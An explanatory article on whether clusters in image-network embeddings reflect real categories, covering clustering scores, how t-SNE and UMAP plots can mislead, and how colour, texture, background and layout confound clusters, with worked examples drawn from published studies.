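# Adversarial and confounding features behind semantic-looking embedding clusters in image networks

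## What is an embedding cluster, and what would make it semantic?

An image encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A given encoder's embeddings all have the same length, so each picture becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers use the distance between two points as a measure of how alike the pictures are. A cluster is a group of images whose points lie closer to one another than to the rest. For example, photographs of dogs often land in one cluster and photographs of beaches in another.

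Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, also use clusters as evidence of what a network has learned. A network trained without the word "dog" might place photographs of dogs close together because it has learned something like the concept, or because many of the photographs share a lawn, a sofa, a typical camera distance or a phone's image processing.

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, cite a medical case of this kind, in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the embeddings of a network trained on chest X-rays. They found a large cluster of images labelled pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) from patients who already had a chest drain. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a network that only detects drains has no diagnostic value. A person could spot the drain by looking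 at the images, but looking does not help when the shared property is invisible.

### From picture to point

A network is a chain of layers. The first computes numbers from small patches of pixels, and each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's. An embedding can come from any layer, but most studies use the last layer before the output. This gives an embedding of 2,048 numbers for ResNet-50, a widely used network of the older convolutional type, and 768 for ViT-B, a vision transformer.

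How well clusters match categories depends on the layer. Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on broad categories only, then checked whether the clusters inside each one matched finer categories that the training labels had left out. The match generally improved with depth, but it rose and fell between neighbouring layers. A simple classifier trained on each layer to name the finer categories improved almost steadily with depth. So a layer can contain the information needed to separate two categories even when their points don't form separate clusters.

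Two measures of distance are common. For embeddings u and v with n numbers each, the Euclidean distance is

d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²]

and the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, its Euclidean distance from zero. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, whatever their lengths. Two embeddings that point the same way with lengths 1 and 10 are therefore identical by cosine and 9 apart by Euclidean distance. Some encoders remove the disagreement. CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI, scales every embedding to length 1 and compares by cosine, as *Make it SING* (2026) describes. For such embeddings d² = 2 − 2cos, and both measures put an image's neighbours in the same order.

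An image's position in the embedding space also depends on how the encoder was trained. The oldest of the three main methods is training with labels. Engineers show the network images with their categories, typically the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k, and adjust it until its output matches. Self-supervised training uses no labels. In its contrastive form, the network receives two altered versions of one photograph, such as two different crops, and training pulls their embeddings together while pushing those of other photographs away. Another form hides large parts of an image and has the network reconstruct them. The third method uses captions. CLIP trains on images with accompanying text from the web, and training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts.

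None of these methods specifies which properties of an image the network should use. Contrastive training rewards any feature that two crops share, including the background. Label training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and even how the labels are defined affects the clusters. When Nguyen and Kornblith shuffled the fine categories at random among the broad ones, so that each broad label covered unrelated things, the fine categories became much easier to recover by clustering. They guess that the simplest way for a network to predict such a label is to learn separate features for each category under it.

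### Finding groups and scoring them

The workhorse for finding clusters is k-means. The user chooses a number k, and the algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Place k starting centres among the embeddings, for instance on k randomly chosen images.
2. Assign every embedding to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

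Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between embeddings and their centres, or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure always stops. It may stop at a poor solution that depends on the starting centres. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times, for example ten, and keep the solution with the lowest sum. *MAD* (2026), a study of microscope images of cells, uses this approach.

The algorithm returns k groups whether or not the data have any. If points are scattered evenly over a square and k is four, k-means will cut the square into four patches. *CLUBench* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of clustering algorithms, defines the output of such methods as groups where none is empty, every item is in a group, and no item is in two. This definition does not require gaps between the groups. A two-dimensional plot does not settle whether there are gaps either.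 *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2026) proves that one cannot always infer the strength of the clustering from the output of t-SNE, a popular plotting method.

Researchers therefore score clusters against labels that people have given the images. The simplest score is purity, the share of images that belong to the most common category in their cluster. If 50 images of cows and 50 of camels are split into two clusters, one with 45 cows and 5 camels and the other with the reverse, purity is 0.9. Some papers, including *MAD*, average the per-cluster shares instead, so a tiny cluster counts as much as a large one. A weakness of purity is that it reaches 1 when every image is its own cluster.

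Normalised mutual information, or NMI, measures how much knowing an image's cluster reveals about its category. With U for the clusters and V for the categories,

NMI(U, V) = I(U, V) / mean(H(U), H(V)).

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about which group a random image belongs to, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one grouping reduces uncertainty about the other. The score runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100. In the example above, NMI is about 0.53, much lower than the purity of 0.9, so it can't be read as the percentage of correct images. NMI also tends to rise with the number of clusters. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the mutual information expected by chance from both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

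Another approach, k-NN classification, does not use clusters. It labels an image by the labels of its k nearest neighbours in the embedding (this k is unrelated to the k in k-means), and the score is the share of images it labels correctly. Because only the immediate neighbourhood counts, it labels both brown cows and white cows correctly even if they form two distant clumps, while k-means may well split the cows or merge one clump with something else. Linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on the embeddings, is even more lenient. Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MIEB*, a benchmark of 50 embedding models, point out that linear probing can find knowledge in embeddings that are not spatially consistent enough to cluster well.

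### What counts as a good score

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, provide perhaps the most useful scores for comparison. They took encoders trained only on ImageNet-1k, used them without further training to embed 26 datasets, and clustered the embeddings with six procedures, including k-means. They ran the same procedures on raw pixels and on embeddings from untrained networks with random weights. The table gives some of their AMI scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the procedures. All columns except raw pixels are for ResNet-50, and the self-supervised version was trained with MoCo-v3, a contrastive method.

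| Dataset | Raw pixels | Untrained | Trained with labels | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 categories) | 2 | 2 | 70 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 9 | 4 | 57 | 57 |
| Oxford Flowers (102 kinds) | 16 | 13 | 62 | 76 |
| Stanford Cars (196 models) | 2 | 2 | 22 | 11 |
| CelebA (1,000 people's faces) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 54 | 37 | 71 | 82 |
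| SVHN (house numbers) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 12 |

A score of 60 is impressive for flowers, where raw pixels reach 16, but it means little for handwritten digits. With spectral clustering, one of the six procedures, raw pixels reach 70 on the digits, the same score as the label-trained ResNet-50. Two handwritten sevens have ink in much the same places, so grouping them doesn't require a learned concept of seven. Lowe and colleagues call the raw-pixel results negligible across all datasets, which is true for most of them but not for the digits.

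Clusters with low scores may still be organised by something the labels don't record. Lowe and colleagues inspected the low-scoring house-number clusters and found that they followed the colour and font of the digits more than their values. Agreement also depends on how fine the labels are. On a collection of plant and animal photographs, it peaked at the middle levels of the biological hierarchy (class or order) and fell sharply for broader groups and for species.

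Newer encoders score higher on the easy sets. In *CLUBench*, Xiao and colleagues ran k-means on CLIP embeddings and report an NMI of 95.1 on STL-10, a set with ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 78.7 on CIFAR-10, and 50.9 on photographs of dog breeds. They warn that the training data of such encoders overlap with some of the test sets, so part of the success may come from category information learned in training. The clustering method also has a large effect. *CAESAR* (2026) reports that one standard method, when it chooses the number of clusters itself, reaches an NMI of 32.5 on CLIP embeddings of CIFAR-10. After a procedure that rearranges those same embeddings, the NMI is 80.0. The paper notes that rearranging cannot create structure the encoder failed to capture.

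It seems fair to call a score good when it is far above what raw pixels and an untrained network achieve on the same images with the same algorithm. But a good score does not identify a fixed set of groups. Nguyen and Kornblith found that repeated training runs of one network gave similar scores but highly inconsistent assignments of images to clusters. Different scores are also not interchangeable. Lowe and colleagues found that AMI was only weakly correlated with k-NN accuracy.

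### Three claims about a semantic cluster

All these scores compare groups with labels, but people who call a cluster semantic often mean more than that. They may be making up to three distinct claims. The membership claim is that the images in the cluster share a category that people would name. The cause claim is that the images cluster because of what they depict, rather than because of some correlated property. The use claim is that the network relies on the grouping in its later computation.

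A network can learn to tell cows from camels by the background rather than the animal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs fails on cows on a sandy beach because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which actual networks misclassified cows in unexpected places such as beaches.

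Suppose every cow in an image collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, and an encoder gives each picture two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for the ground's colour. The shape number is always 0, and the ground number is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. With k = 2, k-means puts all the cows in one cluster and all the camels in the other. Purity and NMI are both 1, so the membership claim holds. The cause claim is false, since a picture of an empty meadow would get the same embedding as the cow pictures.

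Now let the shape number be 3 for cows and −3 for camels, with the ground number as before. The cows sit at (3, 1) and the camels at (−3, −1). A cow on sand sits at (3, −1), which is 2 away from the other cows and 6 away from the camels. It stays with the cows, so here the animal does account for the grouping. But the next layer of the network might use only the ground number. The network would then classify the cow on sand as a camel, even though the embedding placed it correctly. The use claim would fail because the network doesn't use the content that produced the cluster.

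Both encoders score perfectly on the original photographs. To tell them apart, we need pictures in which animal and ground no longer go together, or some other intervention. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that had to distinguish stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network learned position and ignored shape, and nobody could have noticed this from test images with the same layout.

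Grass, in the cow example, is a confounder, meaning a property that goes along with a category in a dataset and could produce the same cluster by itself. This loose sense is common in machine learning, but in causal inference a confounder is a common cause of two things. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recommends keeping the word for the causal sense. Some confounders come from the world, as with cows and pasture. Others come from how someone collected the pictures; in a hypothetical example from the survey, every waterbird photograph, and no landbird photograph, has a photographer's signature. According to Geirhos and colleagues, making a dataset much larger does not by itself remove such properties.

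A confounder becomes a shortcut when a network learns to use it in place of the intended content. In the first encoder above, the ground number becomes a shortcut if a later layer uses it to classify an image as "cow" or "camel".

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint to see, computed to alter how a network processes it. If such a change can move a picture of a cow on grass into the camel cluster while the cow and grass remain plainly visible, then neither the animal nor the visible background fully determines the grouping. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) summarises one explanation, which is that these changes exploit patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but are not robust to small alterations.

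## Can a plot show clusters that the embedding does not have?

Most people see embedding clusters in a two-dimensional scatter plot, where each dot represents an image and the dots of one category form a separate group. An embedding of 768 or 2,048 numbers can't be plotted directly in two dimensions, so a program has to assign each dot a position. This can create gaps that the embedding doesn't have or widen small ones. The two most popular methods are t-SNE, introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), and the newer UMAP.

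### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. With xᵢ for the embedding of image i, the probability of drawing image j as a neighbour of image i is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where k runs over all images except i. The width σᵢ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. Users do not set it directly. They choose a perplexity, and the program searches for the σᵢ that gives each image that perplexity, defined as 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the image's neighbour probabilities in bits. If 30 images had a probability of 1/30 each and all others had zero, the perplexity would be exactly 30, so it works as an effective number of neighbours. Typical values run from 5 to 50.

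The program then combines the two directions into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n images. Each pair of dots yᵢ and yⱼ in the plot gets a similarity too:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of different dots. From a random start, the program moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

This cost is high when close neighbours end up far apart in the plot, and low when distant images end up close together.

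The second similarity falls more slowly with distance than the first, and van der Maaten and Hinton chose it for that reason. A plane has too little room for high-dimensional data. For example, 11 points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. The slower fall lets moderate distances in the embedding become larger in the plot. If we set σ to 1 and leave out the sums, a similarity of half the maximum corresponds to a distance of 1.2 in the embedding and 1 in the plot, while a hundredth of the maximum corresponds to 3 in the embedding and 10 in the plot.

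UMAP starts from a weighted graph that links each image to its k nearest neighbours. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* describes how it then arranges the dots to minimise the mismatch between this graph and a similar one for the plot, this time measured by cross-entropy. Both methods aim to preserve which images are neighbours, not the distances between them.

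### A constant that drops out

To say how much a plot exaggerates, we need a measure of separation that applies to the embedding and the plot alike. The usual one is the silhouette score. For one image, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of a clustering is the average over all images. It runs from −1 to 1. Compact clusters far apart score near 1, and clusters with no separation score about 0.

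Suppose two clusters have 20 images each, with a squared distance of 1 between any two images in the same cluster and 9 between images in different clusters. The distances are 1 and 3, so the silhouette is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √109 ≈ 10.44, which lowers the silhouette to about 0.04.

The t-SNE plot stays the same because adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term in its denominator by the same factor, exp(−100/2σᵢ²), which cancels. In both datasets, at a perplexity of 30, an image from the other cluster is about 0.19 times as likely to be a neighbour as one from the same cluster. A plot that puts each cluster on a single spot, with the spots about 2.1 units apart, matches these probabilities perfectly and has a silhouette of 1.

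Bergam and colleagues prove in general that a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak separation. For any dataset, any grouping of it with a well-defined silhouette, and any fraction above 0 and up to 1, there is another dataset that has that fraction of the original silhouette and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots (the arrangements where the cost has zero slope). They also show that every plot t-SNE can produce, including those with islands, is a possible plot of some dataset in which all distances are almost equal.

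Adding a constant keeps each image's neighbours in the same order, so the plot distorts how far apart the groups are but not which images are closest to each other.

This insensitivity is also part of what makes t-SNE useful to someone who only wants to know whether there are two groups. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the dimension increased, but the plot kept showing two groups.

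Many people first reduce the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The cancellation is then no longer exact, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores. The cancellation isn't exact for UMAP either, but UMAP plots of a single-cell dataset and a nearly unclustered imitation of it showed much the same islands in different positions.

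### One added point, and outliers

A plot can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. When they added one point at the mean of all the others, the groups disappeared from the plot.

In the two-cluster example, the mean originally lies at a squared distance of about 2.5 from every image, farther than the image's own cluster-mates at 1. After we add 100 to all the squared distances between images, the mean lies at about 51, while the nearest cluster-mates are at 101. A point placed at the mean then becomes the nearest neighbour of every image in both clusters and takes a large share of the neighbour probability, which grows as perplexity falls. A single point affected UMAP less, but several such points could change its clusters considerably.

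Extreme outliers have much less effect on a t-SNE plot, which hides them. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that in any finished t-SNE plot of many points this ratio is at most about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while a plain PCA plot kept most of them apart. This happens because t-SNE combines the similarities measured in each direction between two points, which guarantees every point a minimum total similarity to the others and pulls even a remote point towards some of them. A corrupted image whose embedding is far from all others could therefore look like an ordinary member of a cluster.

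### Do real clusters appear, and are visible ones real?

The best defence of t-SNE is a pair of theorems about data that do have clusters. Both concern early exaggeration, a standard trick that multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant such as 4 or 12 during the first steps. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that the dots of a well-separated cluster then contract exponentially fast into a small ball. This left open whether two balls might merge. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed most of that gap. They assume that

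- no cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points,
- the distances within each cluster are close to a single value, and
- the squared distances between clusters exceed those within them by a factor of 1 + γ log n, where γ measures how much the within-cluster distances vary.

Under these conditions, t-SNE will, with high probability, produce a plot in which the distance between any two dots in the same cluster is at most half the distance from either one to any dot outside the cluster.

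The conditions are weak enough to allow clusters that overlap considerably. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, the centres need a separation of only order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, while each cloud has a radius of about d^(1/2). As d grows, the clouds' silhouette can therefore approach zero. Bergam and colleagues do not contradict the earlier theorems, which show that clusters in the data produce clusters in the plot. A reader of a plot needs the converse, that clusters in the plot imply clusters in the data.

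A plot can show clusters that the embedding does not have. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots 500 points of pure Gaussian noise in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot shows dramatic clusters. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them can also mislead. t-SNE drew two clouds at about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other, because it adapts σᵢ to the local density, and the gaps between clusters may mean nothing. Seeing the same pattern in repeated runs does not reliably show that it is real. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), 1,000 UMAP runs on a featureless three-dimensional Gaussian cloud gave nearly identical plots, all with the same false dense and sparse patches. Adding a little noise to the data before each run made such patches less prominent.

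For image networks, the most relevant test is in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024). They used t-SNE to plot embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs from ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. For some images, the network spread its predicted probability over several categories. t-SNE placed many of these ambiguous images inside well-separated clusters, so the plot hid the network's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues detect such cases by shifting one embedding moderately and measuring how far its point moves in the plot.

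Biologists use these plots widely, but Chari and Pachter (2023) conclude in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that the plots are counter-productive even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original gene data with its 30 nearest in the plot. On average, fewer than 14 of the 30 were the same. The average Jaccard distance (1 minus the shared neighbours as a fraction of all neighbours on either list) was above 0.7. They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and the elephant plot preserved the distances within and between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

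*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reproduced the elephant result but objected to the measures. k-NN classification found the right cell type more than 90% of the time in t-SNE and UMAP plots, against less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA. Every plot kept fewer than 40% of the exact neighbours. A dot's neighbours in a t-SNE or UMAP plot are therefore usually of the right type, but often not its neighbours in the original data. So although adding a constant to the squared distances leaves the order of neighbours intact, reducing the data to two dimensions changes it.

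Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the original data. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide to groups. But the scores would also be higher if the plots exaggerated the clusters, and we can't tell from the silhouette scores alone which explanation is right. Lause and colleagues disagree with critics of such plots about whether to look at them at all, but agree that any finding needs checking in the high-dimensional data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, that plots are good for generating hypotheses, which then need separate tests.

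### Coloured dots and chosen images

Even an accurate plot can mislead through its colours. Authors usually colour the dots by category. Van der Maaten and Hinton did this too, and stressed that the labels play no part in placing the dots. Colour is then a fair way to see whether a category stayed together, but it also makes one continuous cloud, half red and half blue, look like two clusters. It helps to look at the plot in a single colour first.

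Drawing order also matters, because later dots cover earlier ones. Chari and Pachter found different digits mixed inside the apparently pure clusters of a handwritten-digit plot, and they suspect that drawing order can hide this mixing. The choice of label matters more. For the cows on grass and camels on sand, colouring the dots by animal gives the same picture as colouring them by ground. Some t-SNE plots separate images by camera or JPEG quality, but readers can't see this if the colours show only what the images depict.

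Many papers also illustrate a cluster with a handful of its images. If 60% of a cluster's images show dogs, nine images drawn at random would all show dogs only about 1% of the time (0.6⁹ ≈ 0.01), but an author who picks the nine can fill the grid with dogs. Choosing the images nearest the cluster's centre is less arbitrary, though these may well be more uniform than the rest. A random draw is better, and papers should state its size. If all nine images in a draw show dogs, the share of dogs in the cluster could still be as low as 72% at 95% confidence; if all 50 in a larger draw do, it could be as low as 94%. Such a grid also leaves out the dogs in other clusters. A second random draw, from all the dog pictures outside the cluster, would show how many kinds of dog the cluster misses.

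### What to compute in the original space

Measuring the embedding itself before plotting it avoids most of these problems. Chari and Pachter recommend comparing the distances within groups with those between groups, and computing the fraction of each point's neighbours that have its label. To show how clusters relate, they suggest a dendrogram, a tree that joins the closest groups first. All of these methods work on full image embeddings.

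The silhouette and the k-NN accuracy are both worth reporting, because one can be low when the other is high. In the example with 100 added to every squared distance, the silhouette is only 0.04, yet k-NN classification with up to 19 neighbours is always right.

A silhouette score also needs a baseline, because k-means can split evenly spread points into groups that score well. For points spread evenly along a line and k = 2, the two halves score about 0.63, almost as high as the real clusters in the example before the addition. A sensible baseline is a set of points drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings, clustered with the same algorithm and k. If the real embeddings score no higher than this baseline, the silhouette score is not evidence of separate clusters.

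## How do colour, texture, background and printed text create clusters that look like categories?

A cluster that beats the Gaussian baseline is a real group in the embedding, but its images may have something in common other than the objects they show. Visible examples include colour, texture, background and printed text. Sharks usually appear against blue water, elephants have wrinkled grey skin, dogs often stand on grass, and X-rays from one hospital may have the same label printed in a corner.

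Colour, texture and background have one advantage in common, which is that they fill a lot of the frame. Many encoders compute an embedding by averaging over all positions in the image. Suppose an animal covers a fifth of a photograph and grass covers the rest, and the network represents grass, dogs, sheep and sand by four perpendicular directions of length 1. A dog on grass then has the embedding 0.8 × grass + 0.2 × dog. Its cosine similarity with a sheep on grass is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, while its similarity with a dog on sand is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. The dog therefore lands with the sheep. Training can correct this, but the network would have to respond four times as strongly to the dog as to the grass before the two counted equally. (Real networks are less tidy, since the numbers for one position also depend on its surroundings.)

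### Colour, and how DeepCluster dealt with it

Colour can come from the object, as with strawberries, or from the place where people photograph it, as with sharks. It was a practical obstacle for early attempts to train networks by clustering. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, introduced DeepCluster, which trains a network without labels by repeating three steps:

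1. Compute an embedding for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means.
3. Train the network to predict each photograph's cluster number, as if it were a label.

The network starts with random weights, so the first clusters depend on whatever features an untrained network responds to. In one example from Caron and colleagues, an untrained network found good matches for a photograph of a sunset, which has a simple structure, but not for a more complex scene. Step 3 rewards the network for predicting these early clusters, so it may well reinforce the features they depend on.

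DeepCluster removed colour from images before training. It used Sobel filters, which replace each pixel with the brightness differences around it and leave mostly edges. Without this step, most of the filters in the network's first layer captured only colour. A linear classifier on that layer then named ImageNet's 1,000 categories more accurately than it did with Sobel filtering (18.0% correct against 13.4%), but a classifier on the last convolutional layer was less accurate (30.6% against 38.2%). Colour seems to have interfered with learning about objects, although it adds little to recognising them. A network trained with labels lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when given Sobel-filtered images.

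The clusters agreed more with ImageNet's categories as training went on. Caron and colleagues called a cluster pure if more than 70% of its images came from one category, and animals and plants had the largest share of images in pure clusters. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because the best number of clusters was 10,000, or about 130 images in each, and the categories included very broad ones such as "animal".

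Visual style still affected the network after colour was removed. Some units in the last convolutional layer responded to kinds of object, but others responded most strongly to blurred backgrounds or to drawings. Wildlife photographers often blur the background, so a unit that responds to blur could help to group photos of animals without responding to the animals themselves.

### Texture, and whether networks depend on it

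Texture is harder to separate from the category because it usually belongs to the object. An elephant's skin has the same texture against any background. The pattern also repeats over the whole body, so the same filters respond at many positions, which raises their average response.

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed that a network can recognise an object from texture alone. A ResNet-50 gave a close-up of elephant skin an 81.4% probability of being an Indian elephant. They then made an image of a cat with elephant skin using style transfer, which combines the outlines of one picture with the surface patterns of another. The network gave this image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. The next most probable classes were a lemur and a black swan, with almost no probability left for any kind of cat.

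The full test has 1,280 such hybrids from 16 categories. If a network names the shape's category n_s times and the texture's category n_t times, its shape bias is n_s/(n_s + n_t). People mostly went by shape. A standard ResNet-50 goes by texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025). The same ResNet-50 learned to classify by shape when Geirhos and Michaelis trained it on a stylised version of ImageNet, so the architecture does not force this result. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) later traced the bias mainly to the training objective and to how engineers alter images during training.

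More recent papers question the test itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that style transfer spreads texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the picture than shape does. Style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of outline. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of the background by masking its texture. This raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images had raised scores on the standard test.

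Burgert and colleagues suppressed one image property at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They showed 50 photographs from each of 16 categories to 12 networks and to 20 people, who saw each photograph for a fifth of a second. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

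| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (transformer, trained with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

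Disrupting local shape did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy. Modern training did not help every design, though, since EfficientNet also had it and kept only 24%. CLIP came closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Burgert and colleagues measured that the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only about 18% of the shape. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture left might still depend on texture a good deal. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In a further experiment, they suppressed two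 properties at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour.

Another approach is to show networks one property in isolation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, collected 6,000 images from 20 categories, half recognisable mainly by shape (such as hourglasses) and half mainly by texture (such as brain coral), and used them to make images containing only shape or only texture. For each image, they recorded the rank of the correct label among all the labels the network can give, then averaged 1/rank separately for the shape and texture images. Texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of the two averages. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.49, which is essentially no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older hybrid images.

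Kim and colleagues also found that the hybrids are hard to recognise by either shape or texture. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape's category on only 4% of the hybrids and the texture's on 21%. A ratio of these two numbers leaves out the other three quarters of the images. The new test, however, measures how well a network can use each property without competition from the other, on categories its designers picked because one property is enough to identify them. It therefore can't show which property the network would rely on in a photograph that has both.

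The 2018 finding still holds for the hybrid images it tested, but it doesn't establish that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture in ordinary photographs, and the newer tests are evidence against that. The newer tests do support a weaker claim, that older convolutional networks depend heavily on small local patterns and that better training often reduces this dependence. It is unclear whether a patch a sixth of the image wide can separate "local shape" from "texture".

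### Clusters in early and late layers

All these tests measure the labels a network gives. Clusters depend on distances between embeddings, which can reflect texture even when texture has little effect on the label. In *DualToken*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) clustered embeddings from SigLIP, a Google encoder that, like CLIP, is trained on images with captions. For each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, they averaged the output of layer 6 over all positions and did the same for layer 26. They then ran k-means with 1,000 clusters on each layer separately.

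The clusters from layer 6 followed colour and texture. One contained window screens and other grid-like meshes, another contained scaly surfaces, and others were mostly red or blue. The clusters from layer 26 followed what the images depicted. The evidence is a set of example images rather than a score, so we do not know how many of the 1,000 clusters fit this description. Still, a red cluster from an early layer could easily pass for "fire engines" or "strawberries" if the dataset had few other red things.

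Depth alone does not produce clusters based on content. Song and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture from scratch, but only to reconstruct its input images. A language model given this network's embeddings scored 47.5% on a standard set of questions about pictures, compared with 78.5% when given the original encoder's. The late layers of SigLIP seem to represent content because matching images to captions requires it.

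### Background and layout in a denoising network

Removing noise from an image does not require a network to label objects. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to recover clean ImageNet photographs from versions with random noise added. Diffusion image generators use networks of this kind. The middle of their network has 512 channels, each of which responds to some pattern. They averaged each channel over all positions in the image and over many samples of noise, which gives an embedding of 512 numbers.

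Some channels specialised in subjects such as dog faces, birds on branches or regular lattices. But when Kadkhodaie and colleagues ran k-means on the embeddings, the clusters followed the general look of the scene more than the object. One cluster contained various sea creatures on blue backgrounds, another athletes or dogs on grass, and another various round objects. Dogs were grouped by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced rather than make. They drew the example images at random from the clusters, which makes them more trustworthy than hand-picked ones.

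Layout can affect the average, even though averaging over positions should discard where things are. The network pads the image with zeros at the edges, and in the deeper layers the influence of this padding reaches far into the picture, so a channel's response varies with position. The placement of large structures, such as a horizon, can then change the average.

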